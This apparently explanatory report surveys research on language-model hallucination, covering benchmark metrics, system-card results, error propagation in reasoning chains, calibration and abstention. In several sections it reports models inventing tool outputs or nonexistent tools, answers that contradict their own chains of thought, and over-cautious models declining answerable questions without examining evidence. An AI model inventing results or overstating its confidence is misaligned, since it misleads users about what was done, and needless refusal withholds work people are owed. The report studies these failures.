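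The same circuit can misfire without any interference. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall an actual paper. The circuit treats recognising a name as a sign of knowing a particular fact about the person, but the model can recognise the name without knowing the fact.

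This suggests that hallucinations should be most common for half-known subjects, since nothing suppresses the model's refusal when a person is completely unknown, and the facts are available when the person is famous. The direct evidence is limited to a few prompts to a single small model, and the researchers' method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides independent support from Google's Gemma 2, which has internal signals that separate known from unknown names. Strengthening these signals could make the model refuse questions about known names or invent details about unknown ones. That work came out a few months before Anthropic's, so it is not a replication, and neither study establishes that the models of late 2026 work the same way.

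### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the best-known public test of whether models abstain when they should. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The questions come from academic and industry sources in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

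The headline "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15/20 = 75% | 15/95 = 16% |
| Model B | 30 | 7 | 63 | 7/70 = 10% | 7/37 = 19% |

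Model B has a much lower hallucination rate, yet an answer from it is slightly more likely to be wrong. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often a user will read something false.

Most of the following figures come from two Artificial Analysis posts, one from October 2026 on the launch of Gemini 4 Carbon and one from November on GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for Carbon at medium effort and the effort setting for Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which lists the current standings.

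| Model | Developer | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

When Astra didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, while Argon nearly always declined or answered only in part. Carbon's two results suggest that the effort setting alone can make a large difference. For uses where a false answer is much worse than none, such as checking drug interactions, the Gemini models look safer. Even if Argon got no questions right, it would give wrong answers to no more than about 4% of them.

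However, a low rate does not mean that a model knows much. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone. In the current standings, another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which adds correct answers, subtracts wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads with 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, give or take a few points for rounding, which is close to Astra's and means that even the leading model guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't know the answer to. Much has still changed since the test's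 launch, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

The test now also counts toward a mainstream ranking, the firm's overall Intelligence Index, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Accuracy on these questions has a weight of 10% in the index, and the hallucination rate, reversed so that a lower rate scores higher, has a weight of 5%. This penalizes wrong guesses, but it can also lower a model's score for giving more correct answers. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions earns 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate of 50%. If it instead answered those last 20 questions correctly, it would earn 8 points for accuracy but none for its hallucination rate, which would rise to 100% because every question it missed would now be a wrong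 answer. Its total would fall from 8.5 points to 8. The rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues avoids this flaw because it scores each question separately.

### Hallucination tests in system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without search or other tools. The sets are AA-Omniscience, Google's SimpleQA Verified, the twelve-language ECLeKTic, and a set of hard questions that people wrote for Anthropic. The main measure is again correct minus incorrect answers.

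Mythos 5 had a higher net score than every earlier Claude model on two of the four tests and matched the best of them on the other two. It gained by getting more answers right, whereas its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, had gained mainly by abstaining more. Opus 4.8 still gave the fewest wrong answers on three of the four tests, so a company choosing between them on net score alone would pick the model that states more falsehoods.

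The questions in the ECLeKTic benchmark most resemble the rare facts in the theory. They come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of them wrongly and was unsure about 55.2%. Although it answered only about a third correctly, it could recognise most of the gaps in its knowledge.

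Anthropic also tests whether models go along with a user's false assumptions. One test asks about something that doesn't exist, first directly ("Does X exist?") and then as if it did ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 came second. In two further sets of 500 prompts, the user asks for something the model can't do, such as running code without a tool to run it, or refers to an attachment that isn't there. Inventing the code's output counts as a hallucination. Anthropic built the missing-tool set from prompts that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, so it warns that the comparison makes this older model look worse than it should.

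For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI tested the model on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, instead of on exam questions. After removing identifying details, OpenAI checked whether Astra's reply contained any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains at low reasoning effort. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported OpenAI's figure for a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which cut inaccuracies on flagged conversations by 37.3%.

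This sample is closer to what people use chatbots for, but its selection limits what the results can show. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison between models may also overstate the newer one's improvement. Answers vary by chance, so even an old model would avoid some of its flagged errors on a second try, and part of any improvement over the models that supplied the sample could be luck. Users also can't flag errors they don't notice, so the sample leaves out the fluent, plausible ones that do the most damage.

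OpenAI's earlier reports defined "hallucination rate" differently. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 44% accuracy and a 52% hallucination rate for an October 2025 version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The two add up to 96%, which suggests that the rate is a share of all questions and that the model abstained on about 4%. The Artificial Analysis formula divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, so the same answers would have a rate of 52/56, or 93%.

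## How errors arise and spread within a chain of thought

Questions in tests such as SimpleQA each require a single fact, but many questions people bring to an assistant take several steps, and a mistake in an early step can carry into the later ones. Suppose a parent writes that their five-year-old weighs 44 pounds and asks how much of a medicine to give at 15 mg per kilogram (a dose invented for this example). The right answer is 300 mg, since 44 pounds is about 20 kg. If the model writes "the child weighs 44 kg" in its chain of thought, it may then multiply by 15, get 660 mg and work out how many tablets that makes. Only the first step is wrong, but the answer is more than twice the right dose.

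The error spreads because the model builds on what it has already written, and nothing in the context marks "44 kg" as less reliable than what the parent typed.

### Fifty steps at 98%

If each step in a 50-step chain has a 98% chance of being right, regardless of the earlier steps, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of a chain with no errors is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If p is the accuracy of a single step, the model has a probability s of completing ln(s)/ln(p) steps without an error. For s = 0.5, that is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 98% to 99% would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it doubles the number of steps the model can complete.

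Real models do sometimes go back and check earlier steps. In the medicine example, a model might notice that 44 kg is very heavy for a five-year-old and reread the message. If it caught half of its errors this way, each step would in effect be 99% reliable, and the chance of a sound chain would rise to about 60%. Catching nine errors in ten would raise it to 90%. It is less clear how often self-checking works. Hu and colleagues describe research in which models that reflected on their answers mostly confirmed what they had already written and rarely changed the answer.

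The average accuracy of a step doesn't determine how many chains contain an error, because errors aren't independent. A chain of fifty steps with 98% accuracy per step contains one error on average. If errors were independent, 36% of chains would have none. If they come in clusters of five, only one chain in five has any, so 80% have none.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors lead to more errors. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and in every turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an old mistake did not count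 twice. Accuracy still fell over later turns.

Part of that decline came from the longer context. To isolate the rest, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too were less accurate after one with errors.

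Reasoning models did not show this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one, apparently because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. This is encouraging for long conversations, but we can infer little from it about the medicine example, where the mistake is inside the chain the model is still writing.

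### Loops, contradictions and invented steps

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a chain of thought can go wrong on factual questions. One is "flaw repetition", in which the model keeps returning to the same flawed idea in slightly different words. When they asked DeepMath-Zero, a small reasoning model, what one character said to another in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, it produced a line about life being "a game of fear", then repeated versions of it until it reached its output limit without giving an answer.

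In the other pattern, the model's answer doesn't match its chain of thought. A different model, asked who founded the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers, tentatively concluded in its chain that it was Freddie Keppard, then named Fred Hager in its answer. Yao and colleagues treat Keppard as correct, but the bandleader was Jelly Roll Morton, so both names were wrong. A reader who saw only the answer could not tell that the model had reached a different conclusion in its chain.

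Both patterns account for a minority of wrong answers. Among DeepMath-Zero's errors on two sets of factual questions, 15% to 18% involved repetition and 4% to 5% involved a mismatch. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had more complete training, about 6% involved repetition and 1% a mismatch. Another language model classified the errors, so these percentages are approximate.

A model can also invent facts in its chain of thought to fill a gap in its knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. At low reasoning effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it guessed that a man had received recognition from an AI association "maybe in 2005", added supporting details it could not check, and became "fairly sure" of the date, which was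 wrong.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias and point out that wrong answers first appear proportionally earlier in longer chains. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first came up 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's chains at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably came up later when counted in tokens. The high-effort chains also had more text after that point, in which the model kept returning to the same answer.

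A program that reads the steps as they appear could catch some of these errors, such as loops and contradictions, which are visible in the text. Invented details are harder to catch because they can look just like remembered ones.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Yao and colleagues recount that OpenAI found o3 hallucinated more than o1, an older and less capable model. DeepSeek had reported the opposite for its reasoning model R1, which scored higher on SimpleQA after its reasoning training. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the disagreement they started continues.

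Yao and colleagues tried to resolve it by grouping reasoning models by training method and comparing each with the model it came from. Four had a full course of training, which consists of fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. All four became more accurate on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. R1, for instance, answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

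Models trained with only one of the two stages mostly got worse. MiMo-7B, trained with reinforcement learning alone, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. A small Llama model trained only to imitate R1's chains fell from 63.2% to 47.2%. Some drops were much smaller, and a few scores rose slightly.

These results measure accuracy, so they can't show whether a model hallucinated more or just declined to answer more often. The researchers also used models that other teams had trained on different data, so the missing stage may not have caused the difference.

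The surveys tend to suggest that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. In their review of trustworthiness, Wang and colleagues describe several studies in which reasoning models did worse, including on questions that have no answer. They include Yao and colleagues' study, although its results were mixed. Hu and colleagues also see growing evidence of a problem but consider the matter unsettled for fully trained models. They cite a 2025 study by Li and Ng in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

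### Reading a scene and predicting what happens next

Some of the disagreement may come from treating hallucination as one thing. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose right answers come from a simulator or a recorded log, and counts any false answer as a hallucination. The questions cover small grid maps (839 questions), chess positions (350) and records of software agents working on a computer (529). Perceptual questions are about what is in front of the model, such as whether a red ball is visible. Causal questions are about what will happen, such as which squares a rising flood will have covered by a given step.

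On the maps, turning on extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on perceptual questions but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on causal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The other two settings did not, as these results for Sonnet 4.6 show.

| Questions | Wrong without thinking | Wrong with medium thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Maps, perceptual | 2.8% | 1.1% |
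| Maps, causal | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Maps, all | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Chess, causal | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Chess, all | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Computer records, causal | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Computer records, all | 20.8% | 17.8% |

GPT-5.5's error rate on the causal map questions stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every effort setting. In chess, thinking cut its overall error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%. The comparison favours thinking, though, because models without it had only 256 tokens per answer, which left little room for working.

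Liu and colleagues suggest that causal questions require a model to simulate the future, and that a longer chain gives it more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. In the flood example, one wrong guess at step three about which squares are under water would spoil every later step. They did not test this hypothesis by counting invented states in the chains.

Misleading cues could be another cause. On one causal level, Opus 4.6 did worse with a notice that correctly stated the game's rule than without one. Thinking raised its error rate from 42.0% to 46.1% with the notice, but barely changed the rate of about 28% without it. Sonnet 4.6 didn't follow this pattern, so the notice can't be the whole explanation.

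### Terms and tools that don't exist

In other tests, the right response is to decline. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up more than 62,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then either asked models whether each thing existed, or assumed it did and asked for its meaning, date or place. Any reply that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination.

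Jung and Gonen tested two open reasoning models with questions that assumed an invented term was real. Asked what the term meant, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B hallucinated 67% of the time and gpt-oss-20b, at low effort, did so 55% of the time. Of the models they did not class as reasoning models, Qwen3-8B hallucinated 9% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 87%. These figures compare different models, not the same model with and without reasoning, so the gaps could come from any difference in training.

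The rate of inventions did not rise steadily with more reasoning. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to medium effort, its rate fell for every type of question. For questions about the meanings of invented terms, it fell from 55% to 41%. However, at medium effort the model often ran out of room before answering, and Jung and Gonen excluded those cases. If the unfinished chains were the most likely to end in an invention, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

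In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models invent tools. They wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with a particular tool, then withheld that tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model failed if it made up a tool or misused the one it had. Such failures are especially serious in an agent, because the user may believe that a booking or payment went through when it did not.

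Yin and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same data with the same rewards for successful tool use. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other acted directly.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
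| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

This comparison is the closest these studies come to a controlled experiment on reasoning itself. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, so its behaviour may have changed more only because the training had more effect. Comparing the two versions at equal scores on the training task would help test this.

In another experiment, reinforcement learning on school mathematics alone also increased invented tool use, so practice with tools can't be the only cause. Turning on thinking in existing models had less effect. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four answers out of 296. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. These experiments used only small open models, and most commercial agents run on much larger ones.

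### More effort, more attempts

Zhao and colleagues tested how longer reasoning affects reasoning models. They ran 14 models on three sets of factual questions without search or other tools, and told most of them to answer only if they were sure. Longer reasoning made little consistent difference to most models' accuracy. Its effect on the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, varied by model. On SimpleQA, the rate rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5, but fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

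To find out why, they examined questions on which a model hallucinated at only one of the two effort levels. When gpt-oss-20b hallucinated only at the higher effort, it had declined the same question at the lower effort in 95% of cases. When Grok-3 mini hallucinated only at the lower effort, it declined at the higher effort in 93% of cases. Effort mostly changed how willing the models were to answer and had little effect on what they knew.

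The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers, multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 20 right. If it thinks for longer, answers 60 and still gets 20 right, its accuracy over all 100 questions is still 20%, but its hallucination rate has doubled from 20% to 40%.

The theory behind this extends the argument about birthdays from the previous section. A model that reasons without looking anything up can draw only on its weights, so its answer can't contain more information about the truth than the weights do. In symbols, I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M), where A is the correct answer, R the model's response, M the model, and I the information that one gives about the other. If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of failing to give the right one is at least

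1 − (I(A; M) + ln 2)/ln m

For a birthday that the model never encountered, I(A; M) is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since the true figure is 99.7%. It limits only accuracy and doesn't predict whether a model that doesn't know the answer will guess or decline.

Longer reasoning helps when the model can find more information. On a set of questions that require hard-to-find information, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% as reasoning effort increased, and its hallucination rate fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change its accuracy and raised its hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

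Extra effort increased gpt-oss-20b's hallucinations on real questions in one of these studies and reduced them on invented terms in another, which shows how much the set-up matters. Jung and Gonen's exclusion of unfinished chains may partly explain the difference, and so may the type of question. A model that reasons for longer about a real but obscure person may recall fragments that look like an answer, but if the term is invented, it may find that there is nothing to recall.

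In the Artificial Analysis results described earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher hallucination rate at high effort. This is also consistent with the model guessing more readily, but two settings of one model don't establish a trend.

### What could explain the differences

One possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Such rewards favour guessing for the same reason that right-or-wrong test scoring does. Hu and colleagues report research in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on unanswerable questions. They also cite Li and Ng, who say that rewarding only the final answer makes training unstable and keeps the model's predictions uncertain, which pushes it towards wrong answers. But this kind of reward can't be sufficient, because both versions of Qwen2.5-7B in the tool experiment had the same reward and only the one that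 reasoned became drastically worse.

Yao and colleagues favour incomplete training as the explanation. This fits the accuracy results, and they found that confidence matched accuracy better after full training and worse after partial training. They report further support from a test of whether a model's internal activity predicts that it will answer correctly. But nine of the ten figures printed for that test are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the paper, so I would give that result no weight.

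Qwen3-32B does not fit this explanation well. It was fully trained, and turning thinking on made it more accurate on both of Yao and colleagues' question sets. Yet in Yin and colleagues' tests, thinking made it more likely to invent or misuse tools. When it had no tools, its failure rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8%. A model can evidently become better at recall and less likely to decline at the same time.

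The remaining explanation, the number of attempts, has the most direct evidence for factual questions, because Zhao and colleagues followed the same questions across effort levels. It does not explain why a model becomes more willing to answer, though final-answer rewards could be the reason. It also does not easily account for the causal map questions in HalluWorld, which had definite answers, so declining to answer would have been wrong too.

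A training experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take several copies of one model and fine-tune half of them before reinforcement learning. Within each half, they would reward some copies only for correct answers and others also for declining to answer when they would have been wrong. If the reward causes the hallucination, changing it should reduce hallucination with or without fine-tuning. If the lack of fine-tuning causes it, adding fine-tuning should help even when only correct answers are rewarded.

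To test whether the gap in wrong answers comes from how often the model attempts an answer, researchers could require an answer to every question, with thinking on and off. If the gap disappears, thinking mainly changed whether the model chose to answer. If it remains, the chain itself is introducing errors, and they could then replace a suspect step with a correct one, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

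## Overconfident inference

A model that answers when it should have declined is usually overconfident, but overconfidence is hard to detect from a single answer. The diagnosis of a tension headache may turn out to be right even if the model was overconfident, and one dry day doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong to give a 90% chance of rain. Researchers therefore compare a model's confidence with its accuracy across many answers.

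### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_g/N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here N is the number of answers and n_g the number in group g. The Brier score does without groups and averages a squared error over individual answers:

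Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula, p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about drug interactions, gives 90% confidence every time and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one group, so the calibration error is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. An assistant that gave 50% confidence every time would get the same Brier score.

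If the assistant had said "70%" for all 100 answers, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.21, but the user couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If it had instead said "100%" for 50 answers, all of them right, and "40%" for the other 50, of which 20 were right, the calibration error would still be zero. But the Brier score would drop to 0.12, and the user would know which half to check. This is a good reason to report both measures. The calibration error also depends on how wide the groups are, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group can cancel out.

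Both formulas need a right answer to compare with. When the right response is to point out that information is missing, researchers usually count how often the model abstains. Much of the evidence on overconfidence comes from these counts.

### Where confidence shows

A model's confidence can appear in its token probabilities, in a figure it states, or in its tone. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of an answer token such as "B". Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. Researchers can instead sample many answers, group them by meaning and measure the share in the largest group.

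Researchers measure stated confidence by asking the model for a percentage, or a word such as "likely", and comparing it with the model's accuracy. The model generates that percentage the same way as any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning can make stated confidence more reliable, and that with the right prompt larger models estimate their chance of being correct more accurately than smaller ones.

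Most users never ask for a percentage and instead judge an assistant's confidence by whether it writes "this is" or "this may be". Researchers measure this tone by having people or another model label answers that hedge. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues did this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) for wrong answers to questions that people find easy. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. With a second judge model, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. The researchers didn't label correct answers, so the results don't show whether Anthropic's models are better at detecting their errors or just hedge more in general.

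A model's confidence in the same answer can differ depending on how it is measured. In the headache case, a model might give "tension headache" a probability of 60%, answer "90%" when asked how sure it is, and write "this is a tension headache" without qualification. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a mismatch of this kind in reasoning models, whose internal activity reflects whether a problem can be solved even when they don't state in the answer that it can't.

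### Filling in what the user left out

Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give after a vet prescribes 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A model that assumes the dog weighs 20 kg without saying so will answer 100 mg. The arithmetic is correct, but the dose could be several times too high for a terrier.

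AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, drawn from 20 datasets. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have, counting caveats and requests for clarification as well as "I don't know". The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing. Size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights did about equally well. The judge that labelled the answers was a small model with 88% accuracy, so modest differences between models are unreliable.

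Training may encourage overconfident inference. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the open Tülu models after successive stages of training and found that the first stage, fine-tuning on example responses, sharply reduced how often the models abstained on questions with missing details. They suggest that such questions are rare in the training examples, which would give the models little practice at asking for more information.

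All the models in AbstentionBench are now old, but newer models have the same problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the models it tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The study also used a language model to judge from the chains of thought whether a model had noticed the gap. After extra reinforcement learning, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed the gap in 77.8% of these questions and abstained on 63.6%, so it noticed the gap and still answered on at least 14.2%. It answered without noticing on up to 22.2%, so failing to notice may have been the more common failure, even though the study focuses on models that notice the gap and answer anyway.

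Models can also make assumptions even when a question leaves nothing out. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise.

### Settling on an early guess

In a conversation, a model may commit to an answer before the user has given all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) studied this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asks how long he needs, then gives the facts one message at a time. If the melting comes last, a model that answers one message too early will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

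The researchers prepared 600 such instructions, for tasks that included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, and ran them on 15 models. Models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction piece by piece than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models given all the pieces in a single list kept 95% of their original performance. Receiving the pieces separately even gave the models an advantage, because they often had several tries and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

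Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in the good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

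Another of their experiments suggests that the early guesses themselves make later answers worse. When the simulated user repeated all the facts in one message at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 when it got the same list in a fresh conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier turns, including its own wrong attempts, probably account for the remaining 14-point gap.

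Later studies find the same effect but disagree about its cause. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) reports drops in accuracy of up to 65% even though every fact was still in the context. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user wants. Consistent with that view, small models in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance after being trained to imitate their own single-message behaviour. The paper reports that even frontier models still perform worse in multi-turn conversation than on single messages.

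Real users seldom give exactly one fact per message, so the size of the drop in ordinary use is uncertain. But in a smaller test by Laban and colleagues, splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to cause the problem. For example, a user might ask about a headache and mention warfarin only in the next message, after the assistant has already recommended aspirin.

### Generalising beyond the source

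A summary can overstate a source without inventing anything. For example, "the drug reduced pain in the 60 adults we tested" might become "the drug reduces pain", a claim that also covers children and everyone else the researchers didn't test.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and asking for accuracy did not solve the problem. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones.

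Recent models are also overconfident when they judge how original an idea is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work through a scientific scenario with Claude Mythos 5.2. The card describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were, and it cited literature that was only superficially relevant. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

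The card uses "calibrated" loosely here. The quoted passage gives no confidence figures to compare with outcomes, so this is an expert judgement, not a measured calibration error. The judgement probably applies to the public model too, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Novelty is especially hard to be sure about because calling an idea new is a claim about everything already published, and a model that can't recall a similar paper has only weak evidence that none exists.

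### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no right answer however much detail the user adds, and their wording affects how often a model makes up an answer. Jung and Gonen asked six small, widely used models about terms and names they had invented. The models made up an answer 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The models that most often declined to answer questions about invented terms also tended to decline more often for real ones, so some of their apparent caution was indiscriminate.

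Newer models are much better at indicating when they can't answer a question. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images, and lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. That is the right answer to 12 of the questions, each of which was run three times. Ten models gave it in at least 30 of the 36 runs, but Kimi K2.5 gave it in only 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

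Some of the cautious models were too cautious. The table shows how two OpenAI models did on 41 answerable questions that required a map, with three runs of each. The counts are calculated from the percentages in *EarthRecord*.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 88 | 25 |

Astra was almost never wrong, but it gave far fewer right answers than Sol. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses w points, Astra scores 50 − w and Sol scores 88 − 25w. Astra scores higher when w is above about 1.6, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 61% in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Most people would set a much higher threshold for advice on drug interactions.

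Astra was sometimes too cautious, however. Among the questions that involved recognising something, it declined 25 in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. When Astra and two similarly cautious OpenAI models declined such questions, they had typically made only two or three tool calls and mostly hadn't looked at an image. They would have done better to look at one before deciding that the evidence was insufficient.

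### Does reasoning training help?

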